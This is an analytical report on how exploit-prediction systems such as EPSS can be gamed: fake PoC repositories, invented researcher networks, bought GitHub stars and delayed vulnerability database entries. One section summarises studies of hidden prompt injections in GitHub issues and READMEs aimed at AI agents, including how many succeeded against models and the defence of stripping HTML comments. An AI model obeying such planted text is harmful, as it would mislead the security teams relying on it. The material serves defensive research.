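Empirical Security trained a classifier on experts' judgements about which repositories contain exploits. Language models first classify the code, and a conventional machine-learning model then uses the results to give each repository a score between 0 and 1. This classifier almost certainly supplies EPSS's GitHub signal, because the company computes EPSS and announced a better exploit-code classifier with EPSS version 5, although its description of the classifier doesn't mention EPSS.

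The newer version described in Empirical Security's *Finding New Exploits with A Bespoke Model* uses more information about a repository's code, files, commits (saved changes) and history. Repositories with exploit code generally have few commits and little variety in their files, because authors rarely update an exploit.

The company has said it accepts a repository as an exploit only if the repository scores at least 0.87. It already has a large collection of known exploits, so it would rather miss a doubtful PoC than add malware to the list.

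The classifier faced a real malware campaign in which attackers spread WebRAT through repositories that claimed to hold exploits for recent CVEs. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) reports that the descriptions were probably AI-written and that victims downloaded a password-protected archive containing decoy files and the malware. None of the 15 fakes scored above 64%, so the cut-off excluded them all. But Empirical Security itself calls 64% "still pretty high", and a cut-off of 50% would probably have let at least one through. The fakes also seem to have contained little or no readable exploit code, which should have made them easier to reject.

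At a cut-off of 0.90, the newer classifier found 81.3% of the repositories with exploit code (its recall), and 98.8% of the repositories it accepted contained exploit code (its precision). Empirical Security gives no figures for the 0.87 cut-off, which it announced separately, possibly for the older version.

The 1 in 83 will change if the mix of repositories changes. Among accepted repositories, the ratio of wrong ones to right ones is

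$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}=\frac{f\,N_{\text{none}}}{r\,N_{\text{exploit}}}$$

*N* is the number of repositories, counted separately for those with and without exploit code, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of repositories without exploit code that get past the cut-off. The published figure makes this ratio 1 to 82. VulnCheck's rejections rose from 96 to 122 per hundred accepted repositories, a factor of 1.27. If the classifier's intake changed by the same factor, its errors would rise from 1 in 83 accepted repositories to about 1 in 66. That is still very good, but the estimate assumes that the new fakes are no harder to recognise than the old ones.

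### What a strict cut-off misses

At 0.90, the classifier misses 18.7% of the repositories that contain exploit code. For well-known CVEs, the effect on EPSS is smaller than this miss rate, because a yes/no feature needs only one accepted repository. If the misses were independent, a CVE with two genuine repositories would lose the signal 3.5% of the time, and one with three would lose it 0.7% of the time. Misses are probably not independent, since repositories for the same CVE often contain similar code.

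A CVE with a single genuine repository would lose the signal 18.7% of the time. Dang and colleagues collected PoC reports from 13 sites and found that 51.7% of the CVEs with any PoC had exactly one. Strict screening therefore does the most harm for obscure flaws. An entry in Exploit-DB or a Metasploit module can make up for the loss, because EPSS has treated those as separate signals.

### From naming a CVE to writing convincing code

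An attacker can create a signal with just a repository title if a predictor only searches for names, but needs code that looks like an exploit if a classifier reads the contents. Having few commits and files doesn't make a fake repository look suspicious, because any new repository has few.

AI tools have made fake exploits easier to produce. Peterson examined one AI-written fake for the libssh2 flaw and thought it could look convincing at a very quick glance, especially to someone who didn't know the flaw. Finding the fault took some knowledge of the attack, because an attacker can reach the flaw only over a particular kind of encrypted connection and the fake didn't encrypt anything. A classifier that recognises what exploits generally look like could easily miss an error of that kind. No published test seems to have measured how well such a classifier detects fakes written to get past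 it.

Running the code would be a stronger check, but a failure doesn't prove that a PoC is fake. Dang and colleagues had eight people try to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from published PoC reports, and only 42 (28%) worked directly. The usual problems were missing instructions and difficulty setting up the vulnerable software. They raised the figure to 78.7% by combining several sources and using language models to fill in gaps and diagnose errors. Rejecting every PoC that failed on the first try would therefore discard most genuine ones, and making a serious effort to get each one working would take far more time per repository.

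Even perfect screening for working code would not stop every decoy, because someone could publish a real exploit for software that hardly anyone uses. The classifier would correctly accept it, and the CVE would look more urgent than it is.

### Broken exploits in the record of attacks

Fake exploits can also affect the labels that predictors learn from, if people run them against real systems. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes a broken exploit attempt in data from GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors across the internet. The request was meant to exploit CVE-2025-20188, a flaw in Cisco's network software, and included a comment naming the CVE. The sender used the hard-coded security token that the real attack needs but sent it to a different address on the device. Horizon3, the security company behind the public PoC, confirmed that the attack would fail, since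 the file it tried to plant would never arrive and wouldn't run if it did.

Because EPSS counts failed attempts, a request like this could mark a CVE as exploited. Whether it does depends on the rule that the sensor uses to recognise the attack. Consider three possible rules for a flaw of this kind:

| What the rule looks for | Broken request | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | Recorded | Recorded |
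| The token and the correct address | Ignored | Recorded |
| The address used in the fake | Recorded | Missed |

The last kind of rule is the worst, because it records the fake as an attack and misses the real one. h0wdy and hrbrmstr warn that engineers could write such rules if several AI-written PoCs share the same mistake and so seem to confirm one another. They also describe a near miss. While working on a rule for one Cisco flaw, h0wdy found PoCs on GitHub that claimed to exploit a related one, CVE-2025-20281, but attacked a different address from the one in the original research. VulnCheck researchers helped settle the matter, which could otherwise have taken a full day.

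If strangers run a fake exploit against internet addresses, their traffic could be recorded as attempted exploitation and the CVE labeled "exploited" in the next training set. The person who posted the fake could therefore poison the model without sending any traffic.

The evidence that this happens is thin. The GreyNoise article shows one broken request, and its sender may have written the code with an AI tool instead of finding it on GitHub. Nobody seems to have measured how many entries in EPSS's attack data come from exploits that could never work. It is also debatable whether the label would be wrong, because EPSS predicts attempts and somebody did try to exploit the CVE. But the label would mislead a security team that wants to know which flaws attackers can use.

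h0wdy and hrbrmstr recommend that engineers test PoCs on vulnerable software, compare independent versions and start from captured traffic. Starting from traffic is the weakest of these suggestions, because their own example of a broken exploit came from captured traffic.

### Language models that sort vulnerability reports

Security teams increasingly use language models to sort vulnerability reports, and Empirical Security's classifier uses them to read code. Text in a repository or advisory might therefore mislead these models. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on an exploit predictor, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models on related tasks.

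A reporter's ordinary enthusiasm can be enough to mislead a model. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight language models to score the severity of flaws in 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws. With the best prompt, models chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Most of the wrong scores were too high, and every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

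Feng and colleagues trace this to how researchers write. Rewards usually grow with severity, so reports describe what a flaw could lead to, and the models treat possible harm as demonstrated. One plausible attack is enough for a high score, but reports rarely contain the evidence a low score needs, that nothing worse is possible. This bias helps decoys, since it takes little to mislead a model that already tends to overrate flaws.

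Most of the eight models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. But a newer frontier model made the same kind of mistake on one report. It inferred an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed and scored the report 6.1 out of 10. When the team rewrote the report to separate claims from observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, so the defence is largely untested.

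Careful wording could also lower a score. The *VLAI* model estimates severity from a flaw's description alone. *VLAI* (2025) warns that a vendor could get a lower rating by leaving out a phrase such as "remote code execution" or describing the impact vaguely, but it does not measure this effect. The key-phrase features in EPSS version 3 had the same weakness, though only the organisations that write CVE records could use it.

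Language models may also invent vulnerability information without anyone planting it. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) made up 100 CVE numbers and asked ChatGPT to describe each one. It wrote plausible advisories for 97 of them, and when asked whether the numbers were real, it identified none as fake. It also wrote plausible advisories for 96 of 100 real CVEs, but 95 of the 100 descriptions had nothing to do with the official ones.

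One person judged all the answers, and the researchers gave the model only the CVE number. Looking up each number in the CVE List would catch invented CVEs, and EPSS wouldn't score them anyway. Wrong descriptions of real CVEs are more of a concern, because people may publish them on sites that EPSS reads for web mentions. *AuthRank* (2025) proposes scoring the credibility of each source a language model uses, since anyone can put false reports or misleading vulnerability data into open threat feeds. This resembles the 2015 list of trusted Twitter users and would have some of the same problems, such as attackers taking over a trusted source.

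Attackers can also target the model directly by hiding instructions in text it will read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for text that people can't see but AI agents receive. They found 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI agents. Only 43 of these were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. Most of the rest came from projects coordinating their own agents. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers use to sort bug reports, review code or run automated tests.

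The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. None succeeded once the researchers removed HTML comments, which are the usual hiding place because GitHub never displays them. Any exploit classifier that reads README files could adopt this simple defence.

However, the study probably provides little evidence about exploit repositories. It also covered README files and found hidden text for AI agents in 107 repositories, including four attacks, but Nakibly and Babo drew most of their README sample from GitHub's two million most-starred repositories. In the revised 2022 Leiden study, by contrast, at least three quarters of the PoC repositories had no stars. Removing hidden comments also does not reduce the bias that Feng and colleagues measured, which came from ordinary visible text.

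Empirical Security's classifier combines the language models' reading of the code with information about files and commits. Planted text would have to influence the language models enough to push the combined score past 0.87. The company doesn't seem to have published a test of how hard that would be.

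## Fake researchers, bought reputation and what they cost

Some people who post fake exploits also invent the researcher who supposedly wrote them. Google exposed one network of invented researchers in 2021, and VulnCheck exposed another in 2023. The attackers behind both networks were trying to infect real security researchers with malware. Neither company's report mentions exploit predictors, but both show how much work attackers put into accounts that experts believe, which matters for any predictor that uses the poster's identity.

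### The North Korean campaign

*New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes the first network, which Google's Threat Analysis Group attributed to hackers backed by the North Korean government. Microsoft published its own findings three days later, and together the two companies listed about two dozen accounts.

The hackers began building a reputation in mid-2020. They retweeted good security content and ran a blog that analysed vulnerabilities that were already public. Some of its posts appeared under the names of real researchers who didn't know who ran it. The hackers' Twitter accounts retweeted one another, and real researchers also shared the blog's links. According to Microsoft, the accounts together had about 2,000 followers, including many prominent researchers, and their posts usually drew several hundred likes or retweets.

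On 14 January 2021 the hackers tweeted a link to a YouTube video that claimed to show a working exploit for CVE-2021-1647, a recently patched flaw in Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program. Several commenters on YouTube pointed out that the video was fake. The hackers then used a second account to retweet the original post and insist that it was "not a fake video".

The hackers used this reputation to approach their targets. They suggested working together on vulnerability research, then sent a programming project containing exploit source code and hidden malware, which ran when the researcher built the project. Other researchers were infected just by visiting the blog, even with up-to-date versions of Windows and Chrome. CISA (2021) said the aim was to steal information, including exploits and flaws that were not yet public.

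Microsoft first noticed the campaign when its security software detected the malware on a victim's computer, not through the faked video. Twitter and GitHub then suspended accounts. By 17 March the same hackers had set up a website for SecuriElite, an invented security company in Turkey. Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers* exposed it two weeks later, before anyone had seen the site deliver malware. One of the hackers' new LinkedIn profiles was for a supposed director at "Trend Macro", presumably meaning Trend Micro.

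### High Sierra Cyber Security

The second campaign began with less preparation. Baines reports in *Fake Security Researcher GitHub Repositories Deliver Malicious Implant* that in early May VulnCheck found a repository that supposedly held an exploit for an unknown flaw in the messaging app Signal. GitHub quickly removed it. A near-copy for WhatsApp appeared under another account the next day, and the takedowns and replacements continued all month.

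The attackers then invented a company, High Sierra Cyber Security, and staffed it with fake researchers. Their GitHub profiles had photographs, followers and a link to a company website that didn't work. Each account offered a supposed exploit for a well-known product such as Chrome or Microsoft Exchange, and some advertised their "findings" on Twitter. The code downloaded malware and ran it. VulnCheck's reviewers recognised the person in one of the photographs as an employee of Rapid7, a real security company.

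SiliconANGLE's *Beware of fake security researchers who deliver malware* (2023) dates VulnCheck's disclosure to 14 June, about six weeks after the first repository. The Record called the campaign elaborate but probably unsuccessful. Baines was less sure, reasoning that the attacker must have kept going because they expected it to work. Nobody seems to have established who was behind the campaign.

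| | North Korean network | SecuriElite | High Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known accounts | 11 Twitter, 6 LinkedIn, 5 GitHub, 1 Keybase, 1 Telegram | 8 Twitter, 7 LinkedIn | 7 GitHub, 4 Twitter |
| Time before exposure | Six or seven months | Two weeks | At most six weeks |
| Mutual support | Retweets, a second account defending the video | Shared company, fake recruiters | Shared company, Twitter accounts promoting repositories |
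| How it came to light | Malware detected on a victim's computer | Google was already tracking the hackers | Routine review of new repositories |

These lifetimes may be a poor guide to how long a network built to change scores would last. Such a network would not need to infect anyone, so security software would have no malware to detect. VulnCheck's reviewers would still have rejected fake exploits that contained no malware, but they would have had less reason to investigate the accounts behind them.

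### Which features the campaigns could have moved

The 2015 Twitter detector would have registered much of the activity in the first campaign. For each CVE, Sabottke and colleagues counted tweets, retweets, replies, favourites, verified accounts and users with more than a minimum number of followers. Several hundred retweets of one post would have far exceeded the 14 tweets that the median CVE received in their data.

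The detector would have missed the evidence that the video was fake, because the doubters posted on YouTube. It would have counted only the original tweet and the second account's defence of it. Doubts on Twitter might not have helped either, since the detector counted words, and a tweet saying "this exploit is fake" contains the word "exploit".

The detector also used the average age of the accounts that mentioned a CVE, and new accounts pull that average down. Suppose 14 people with five-year-old accounts have each tweeted about a CVE, and ten accounts opened six months ago join in:

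$$\frac{14\times 5+10\times 0.5}{24}\approx 3.1\text{ years}$$

A detector could use a drop like that as a warning sign, though a genuinely alarming flaw may also attract new users.

Rapid7 (2021) described CVE-2021-1647 as a high-profile zero-day, so the fake video added a false signal to a CVE that should have had a high score anyway.

The first campaign can't have affected EPSS through Twitter, because the EPSS team only began collecting posts in July 2021. High Sierra could have in principle, because it ran while version 3 was in service and still receiving Twitter data. But EPSS only scores published CVEs, and the names of High Sierra's seven repositories contain no CVE numbers because they advertised supposedly unknown flaws. The link to real CVEs came from the "hot" CVE tags the attacker added to attract victims.

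Those CVEs probably already had real exploit code on GitHub, in which case another repository would not have changed the yes/no feature. Posts from four Twitter accounts would also have made little difference among the thousand or more posts about CVEs on a typical day. A predictor that counted repositories by tag would have been more vulnerable, because each copy would have raised its count.

Fake researchers looking for victims pick CVEs that many people are searching for. Those CVEs already have strong public signals, so fake researchers can add little to their scores. Anyone promoting a decoy would do better with a neglected CVE, like the one Ikar chose in the live EPSS test. The two campaigns are therefore good evidence that people can build such networks, but weak evidence that the networks distort predictions.

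A blog like the North Korean one could have a more lasting effect now that EPSS counts web mentions. Accurate write-ups, posts by known researchers and links from respected accounts might make it look like a reasonable source to include. If the EPSS team included it, its owners could raise the mention count of any CVE they chose. There is no sign that this has happened, and the main safeguard is the team's choice of sites.

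### Bought stars on GitHub

A GitHub star works much like a "like" on social media, and many people treat a repository's star count as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, first posted in 2024 and updated for a conference in 2026, He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for stars that people had probably bought or traded.

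The tool looked for two patterns. In the first, an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else. In the second, many accounts star the same repositories at around the same time. The tool flagged groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find it hard to avoid both patterns because, to deliver orders on time, they either use throwaway accounts or reuse the same ones.

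The search flagged 6.0 million stars. Some were on popular projects that had probably never bought any, because fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected stars made up over a tenth of all stars and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 suspected stars and they made up over half of that month's total. That left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

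Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so the team counted how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared by January 2025. About 90% of the repositories and 57% of the accounts were gone, compared with 5% and 4% in random samples. The tool also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign that had used fake stars. The list probably includes a few honest projects, but the overall evidence is convincing.

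The trade grew sharply in 2024. That July, one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign behind it. Of the repositories with suspected campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. Judging by their names, the deleted repositories offered pirated software, cryptocurrency bots and game cheats, which the team thinks were mostly a cover for malware.

The study has no category for exploit repositories, and it would have missed most small purchases because it ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. But the trades in fake stars and fake exploits may be moving closer together. ThaiCERT reports that the people spreading WebRAT through fake exploits had earlier spread it to gamers through cheats for games such as Roblox, and "roblox" is among the most common words in the names of the deleted repositories.

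Stars cost between $0.10 and $2.00 each in July 2024, so 50 would have cost between $5 and $100. A fake with 50 stars would have more than most real exploits, because the Leiden researchers found that at least three quarters of PoC repositories had none. EPSS version 3 did not use stars as a feature, and Empirical Security doesn't list them among the inputs to its exploit-code classifier. These figures are a good reason to keep leaving stars out.

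Buying stars did little to attract real ones. In the team's statistical model, doubling the number of fake stars in a month was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month, while doubling the number of real stars was associated with about 29% more. From the third month on, a larger total of fake stars was associated with slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and people who buy stars may also run worse projects. Still, they suggest that an attacker can't count on a small purchase to attract real attention that would spread to other signals.

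### What accounts cost now

The best current data on the price of new accounts comes from University of Cambridge researchers, who track the cost of passing the text-message check that platforms use to confirm new users. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) presents their analysis, and their index covers more than 500 platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives an average of $0.10 for X and a range of $0.08 to about $1 for other platforms. Country averages range from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan. The country matters little to someone who wants to post on X, because an account registered anywhere can post about anything.

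The price covers only the text-message check, not email addresses, internet connections that hide the accounts' common origin, or the labour of running the accounts. Some checks also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's checks worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024, at a median asking price of $120. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on a single marketplace, with an average asking price of about $14,400. But asking prices can be much higher than what buyers pay. The 1,590 sales on that marketplace with a disclosed amount averaged about $730.

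Sabottke and colleagues' 2015 budget was 15,000 accounts for $255, enough for 300,000 false tweets at 20 per account. The same number of accounts at later prices would cost:

| Price used | Per account | 15,000 accounts | Per false post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk accounts, 2015 | $0.017 | $255 | $0.0009 |
| Bulk accounts, 2021 | $0.16 | $2,400 | $0.008 |
| Text-message check for X, 2024–25, all succeed | $0.10 | $1,500 | $0.005 |
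| The same check, if 21% succeed and the buyer pays for failures | $0.48 | $7,100 | $0.024 |
| Established account, median asking price, 2024 | $120 | $1.8 million | $6 |

The cheapest flood now costs nearly six times what it did in 2015, and the true increase is larger because the 2015 price was for a finished account. But a few thousand dollars is still not much of a barrier for a criminal group, let alone a government.

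The last row is closer to what the "full copycat" needs, since that simulated attacker used accounts with convincing statistics. The figure is still rough because it covers all kinds of social media accounts, few of which would have discussed security before. Also, 15,000 accounts would have been about 39% of all those the researchers found for sale, and nobody could buy that many without pushing up the price. At 50 posts per account, the attacker would need only 6,000 accounts, for $720,000, but would be easier to notice.

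An attacker might instead make new accounts look credible by giving them followers. *Chameleon Channels* cites an earlier finding that fake YouTube subscribers cost $16.52 per thousand. If followers on X cost the same, giving 15,000 accounts 100 followers each would cost about $25,000. The accounts could also follow one another for free, but that would create a tight cluster much like the lockstep groups on GitHub. A flood from accounts with passable follower counts therefore probably costs tens of thousands of dollars.

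A network the size of the first North Korean one would cost much less. Two dozen established accounts come to $2,880 at the median price. But the buyer would get someone else's followers and old posts, not an audience of security researchers.

### What has become cheaper

Writing convincing text used to take a person who knew the subject, but language models can now do it for almost nothing. A false post of 50 tokens (the word fragments used to price language models) is long enough to describe a flaw, so 300,000 posts would take 15 million tokens, or $15 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that already used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Attackers now have no reason to post strings of keywords like those in the 2015 and 2018 simulations.

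Attackers can also buy verified badges. In 2015 Twitter gave them only to people and organisations whose identity it had checked, but since late 2022 anyone has been able to get one with a paid subscription, which cost about $8 a month at launch. At that price, badges would cost $120,000 a month for 15,000 accounts, but only $88 for the 11 Twitter accounts in the North Korean network. A detector that still counted verified accounts would therefore be easy to mislead about a single CVE. The account creation date is the only one left of the two features that the full copycat could not fake.

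### What remains costly

An attacker can't fake an account's age, but can register accounts early and keep them alive until they are old enough. GitHub's star sellers have evidently done something similar, since He and colleagues found that the lockstep accounts stayed active for about as long as ordinary users who star repositories. Age is therefore a good defence against someone who needs to influence a score this week, such as an attacker with a new exploit. It is weaker against a seller who can spread the cost of old accounts over many customers. Reusing accounts creates the lockstep pattern, so a defender should look at age and coordination together.

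A record of useful work is harder for attackers to acquire than an old account. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes hackers, probably the same ones, who talked with one researcher for months before sending a malicious file. They had also published a tool on GitHub that was useful to people who analyse software, and updated it several times. The tool could secretly run code that the hackers supplied, and it had been public for about eleven months when Google warned about it.

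This kind of trust is hard to build in bulk, and attackers lose it once they are exposed. When Google published its list in January 2021, all the accounts on it lost their value at once because they had spent months promoting one another. The hackers launched SecuriElite less than two months later, but it had none of the old accounts' history and lasted two weeks.

An automated ranking may be easier to satisfy than a human expert. On the 2015 ranking of trusted users, an account that tweeted once about each of five CVEs, two of them among the 77 exploited ones, would score:

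$$p=\frac{2}{5}=0.40,\qquad q=\frac{2}{77}\approx 0.026,\qquad H=\frac{2pq}{p+q}\approx 4.9\%$$

That is nearly twice the 2.6% for someone who tweeted only about Heartbleed. The North Korean accounts might well have done better than this in their first months by retweeting good security news. The formula's result doesn't depend on whether an account was first with the news or repeated it a week later.

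A ranking would be harder to game if it gave credit only for posts made before the first public evidence of exploitation. Copying other people's reports would not raise an account's score, so an attacker would have to discover real attacks early or give away its own knowledge to build one up. However, honest accounts that mainly pass on news would also lose their credit, and they may be most of the list. Nobody seems to have tested such a ranking on an exploit predictor.

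## Keeping real exploitation out of the public record

An attacker who already has a working exploit can keep it out of the public record by using it against only a few targets and publishing nothing. If the flaw is in the CVE catalogue, a predictor then has little more than the fields of its database record, which look the same for an exploited flaw as for a similar one that nobody attacks. The simulations mostly leave this out, because they assume that attackers can add signals but not remove them.

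### Exploits that leave no public trace

Exploited CVEs often have low EPSS scores. About three quarters of the severe CVEs in Parla's sample scored low until CISA listed them. That count dates from 2024, when EPSS version 3 was in use, and the share may have fallen because newer versions use more sources. In FIRST's much broader data for October 2023, sensors detected attacks on 3,852 rated CVEs, and 1,417 of those (37%) scored below 10%. The two samples probably differ because sensors mostly record attacks aimed at many addresses, while CISA's list also includes flaws that attackers used against only a few victims.

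Neither figure covers exploits that nobody detected. Silence affects the labels as well as the features, because EPSS learns from sensors, and an attack that never reaches a sensor leaves its CVE labeled "not exploited". The model then gets credit for a correct low score. Suppose attackers had also used 500 low-scoring CVEs that month without any sensor noticing. EPSS's real recall would have been

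$$\frac{2{,}435}{3{,}852+500}\approx 56\%$$

and FIRST would still have measured 63.2%.

The record of attacks is patchy even for famous flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that no authoritative source exists on how exploitation varies between regions and industries, and that many organisations collected no data on attacks that used Log4Shell. The board concluded that exploitation had been lower than many experts expected, but found even that hard to establish.

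### Late entries in China's vulnerability database

The best-documented case of suspected official suppression involves the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which is run by an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, published by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future in November 2017, compared CNNVD with the US database, NVD. CNNVD was usually faster, adding a flaw 13 days after disclosure on average, compared with 33 for NVD.

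The analysts looked for exceptions among 17,940 CVEs that entered both databases between September 2015 and September 2017. They picked those that NVD had published within six days and CNNVD only after more than 28. CNNVD normally published 90% of its entries within 18 days, so they thought the extra ten days would rule out delays caused by holidays and staff shortages. That left 268 CVEs, or 1.5%.

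One of these was CVE-2017-0199, a Microsoft Office flaw that CNNVD published 57 days after disclosure. In the meantime, a suspected Chinese group used it against telecommunications analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The longest delay, 236 days, was for CVE-2016-10136, part of a backdoor in Android phone software that sent users' text messages and call logs to servers in China.

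Recorded Future inferred that the ministry was checking serious flaws for usefulness in its own operations before publishing them. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. About 43% of the 268 had a High severity rating, compared with a third of all CVEs, and the company calculated that chance would almost never produce such a difference. But the analysts had selected CVEs that NVD published quickly, and NVD publishes severe flaws faster. Suppose NVD publishes 40% of High CVEs within six days and 25% of the rest (both figures are invented). The High share of any group selected for speed would then be

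$$\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.40}{\tfrac13\times 0.40+\tfrac23\times 0.25}\approx 44\%$$

without any interference in Beijing. The right comparison would have been with all the CVEs that NVD published within six days.

A second argument concerned 32 CVEs exploited by malware that Chinese groups use. NVD published 31 of them before CNNVD, which was normally first 43% of the time. But CNNVD had published 30 of the 32 within six days of disclosure. It came second because NVD was unusually fast, publishing nearly all of them within a day. Recorded Future also checked 13 CVEs linked to the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, and NVD was first for 11 of them. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference between them at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in five. NVD may simply be quick to publish flaws that turn out to be important, whoever exploits them.

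The stronger evidence comes from comparing flaws that one vendor disclosed on the same day. CNNVD published low-severity Cisco flaws after 42 days and more serious ones after 148. For a batch of Microsoft flaws, the delays were 36 and 57 days, respectively. CNNVD may have reviewed serious flaws more slowly for some defensive reason, but Recorded Future found no extra content in the late entries that would explain the wait.

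### How the delay became a signal

Anyone with access to both databases could calculate the delay, so a long delay was a public signal that the ministry might be interested in a flaw. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that the company's analysts looked again in February 2018 and found that the dates had changed.

| CVE | Date in NVD | CNNVD date seen in October 2017 | CNNVD date seen in February 2018 |
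|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-0199 | 12 April 2017 | 7 June 2017 | 13 April 2017 |
| CVE-2016-10136 | 13 January 2017 | 6 September 2017 | 13 January 2017 |

CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 entries, by 57 days on average. The analysts also found 75 newer entries that met the same definition, and CNNVD had backdated 72 of them, for a total of 339 of 343 (99%). They found no changes in the ordinary entries they checked. They had not published the full list of 268, so whoever made the changes must have found the entries by applying the company's method to the database.

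The changes were almost certainly deliberate, since clerical error is unlikely to have hit 99% of one narrow group and none of the ordinary entries in the sample. Their purpose is less certain. Recorded Future treats them as tacit confirmation that the ministry was evaluating flaws for its own use and sees no other logical explanation, but officials embarrassed by a public accusation of slowness might have copied NVD's dates to make the database look prompt. That would still have destroyed evidence, but it wouldn't mean that the ministry had used any of the flaws.

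Neither Recorded Future's reports nor The Register's *China ALTERED its public vuln database to conceal spy agency tinkering* (2018) includes a reply from CNNVD. The Register's account is based on an interview with Priscilla Moriuchi, a Recorded Future analyst who had earlier led the NSA's office for cyber threats in East Asia and the Pacific.

Nobody seems to have measured how well the delay predicted attacks. As a rough test, only one of Recorded Future's own 32 exploited CVEs, CVE-2017-0199, had a delay of more than 28 days, so a predictor that relied on long delays alone would have had a recall of 3% on that list. The changed dates don't help either, because CNNVD altered nearly every late entry, so knowing that an entry was altered adds nothing about that flaw beyond the original delay.

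The changes could do more harm to a model trained on historical data. It would learn that Chinese readers knew about CVE-2017-0199 in mid-April 2017, although the entry did not appear until June. Recorded Future points out that the same error could hurt a company breached in May, because investigators might conclude that the company had ignored a published warning. EPSS was less exposed, since CNNVD is not among the sources for version 3.

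### Later checks on CNNVD

*China* (2024), by the French security company Intrinsec, describes a more recent case. Fortinet disclosed CVE-2024-21762, a critical flaw in its products, on 9 February 2024. The flaw took about 13 days to appear in CNNVD, but its entry there had the same date as NVD's. Intrinsec thinks the most likely reason for the delay is that officials were giving Chinese hackers time to exploit the flaw.

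A single 13-day delay is poor evidence for that, since 13 days was CNNVD's average in 2017 and less than half the delay Recorded Future required for a suspicious case. The false date is more interesting, but it might reflect a habit of recording when a flaw became public instead of when the entry was posted.

*Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards's study for the security company Bitsight, examined far more entries around the start of 2026. People seem to enter the dates by hand. Some fall on 1 January for no apparent reason, and others are years away from the date implied by the entry's number. One mistyped CVE number made a Chinese entry look almost half a year early when it was two days late. Mistakes like these could explain some odd dates, but not 339 changes that all removed a delay.

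Edwards found that CNNVD published within a week of the CVE's release 84% of the time. Edwards had to rely on the dates currently listed, so a backdated entry would count as prompt. Neither Chinese database offers an easily accessible record of changes, so outsiders need their own dated copies to detect an edit.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023) write in *Sleight of hand* that CNNVD's monthly reports stop at November 2017, the month of Recorded Future's first report, and that the ministry wiped the site's historical data. Edwards could still download yearly files of older entries, so those entries either survived or were restored.

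### China's 2021 disclosure rules

China adopted new rules on vulnerabilities in July 2021. They took effect on 1 September that year, and Digital Policy Alert lists them as still in force. The lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out who must do what:

- **Companies that supply a product** must report its flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and risk fines of up to 500,000 yuan.
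- **Researchers** may not publish a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it, unless they go through the supplier and the authorities. They may not exaggerate its danger or give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the supplier.
- **Anyone else** who finds a flaw is encouraged, but not obliged, to report it to the ministry.

Researchers are also banned from publishing tools made specifically for attacks, and from publishing flaws during major national events without police approval. Cary and Del Rosso read the ban on tools as covering PoCs. The wording Duan and Xie give is narrower, but researchers may still withhold PoCs rather than risk a fine.

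These rules suppress some of a predictor's signals more than others. A CVE can still get a record, a severity rating and a vendor advisory once the supplier has a fix, but the rules discourage early discussion and exploit code, which is the most influential family of features in EPSS version 3.

The US government also holds some flaws back. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) note in *Dragon tails* that it reviews the most severe flaws its agencies find, case by case, and decides whether to keep each one for offensive use or tell the vendor. Unlike the US process, China's rules also apply to flaws that private companies find.

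### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The first known dispute over these duties concerned Log4Shell. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, an Alibaba Cloud engineer told Apache about the flaw on 24 November 2021, and the ministry heard of it from a third party on 9 December. Ma (2021) reported in China Daily that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its partnership for sharing threat information for six months. Ma relied on anonymous sources close to the ministry, and another newspaper cited an internal ministry document.

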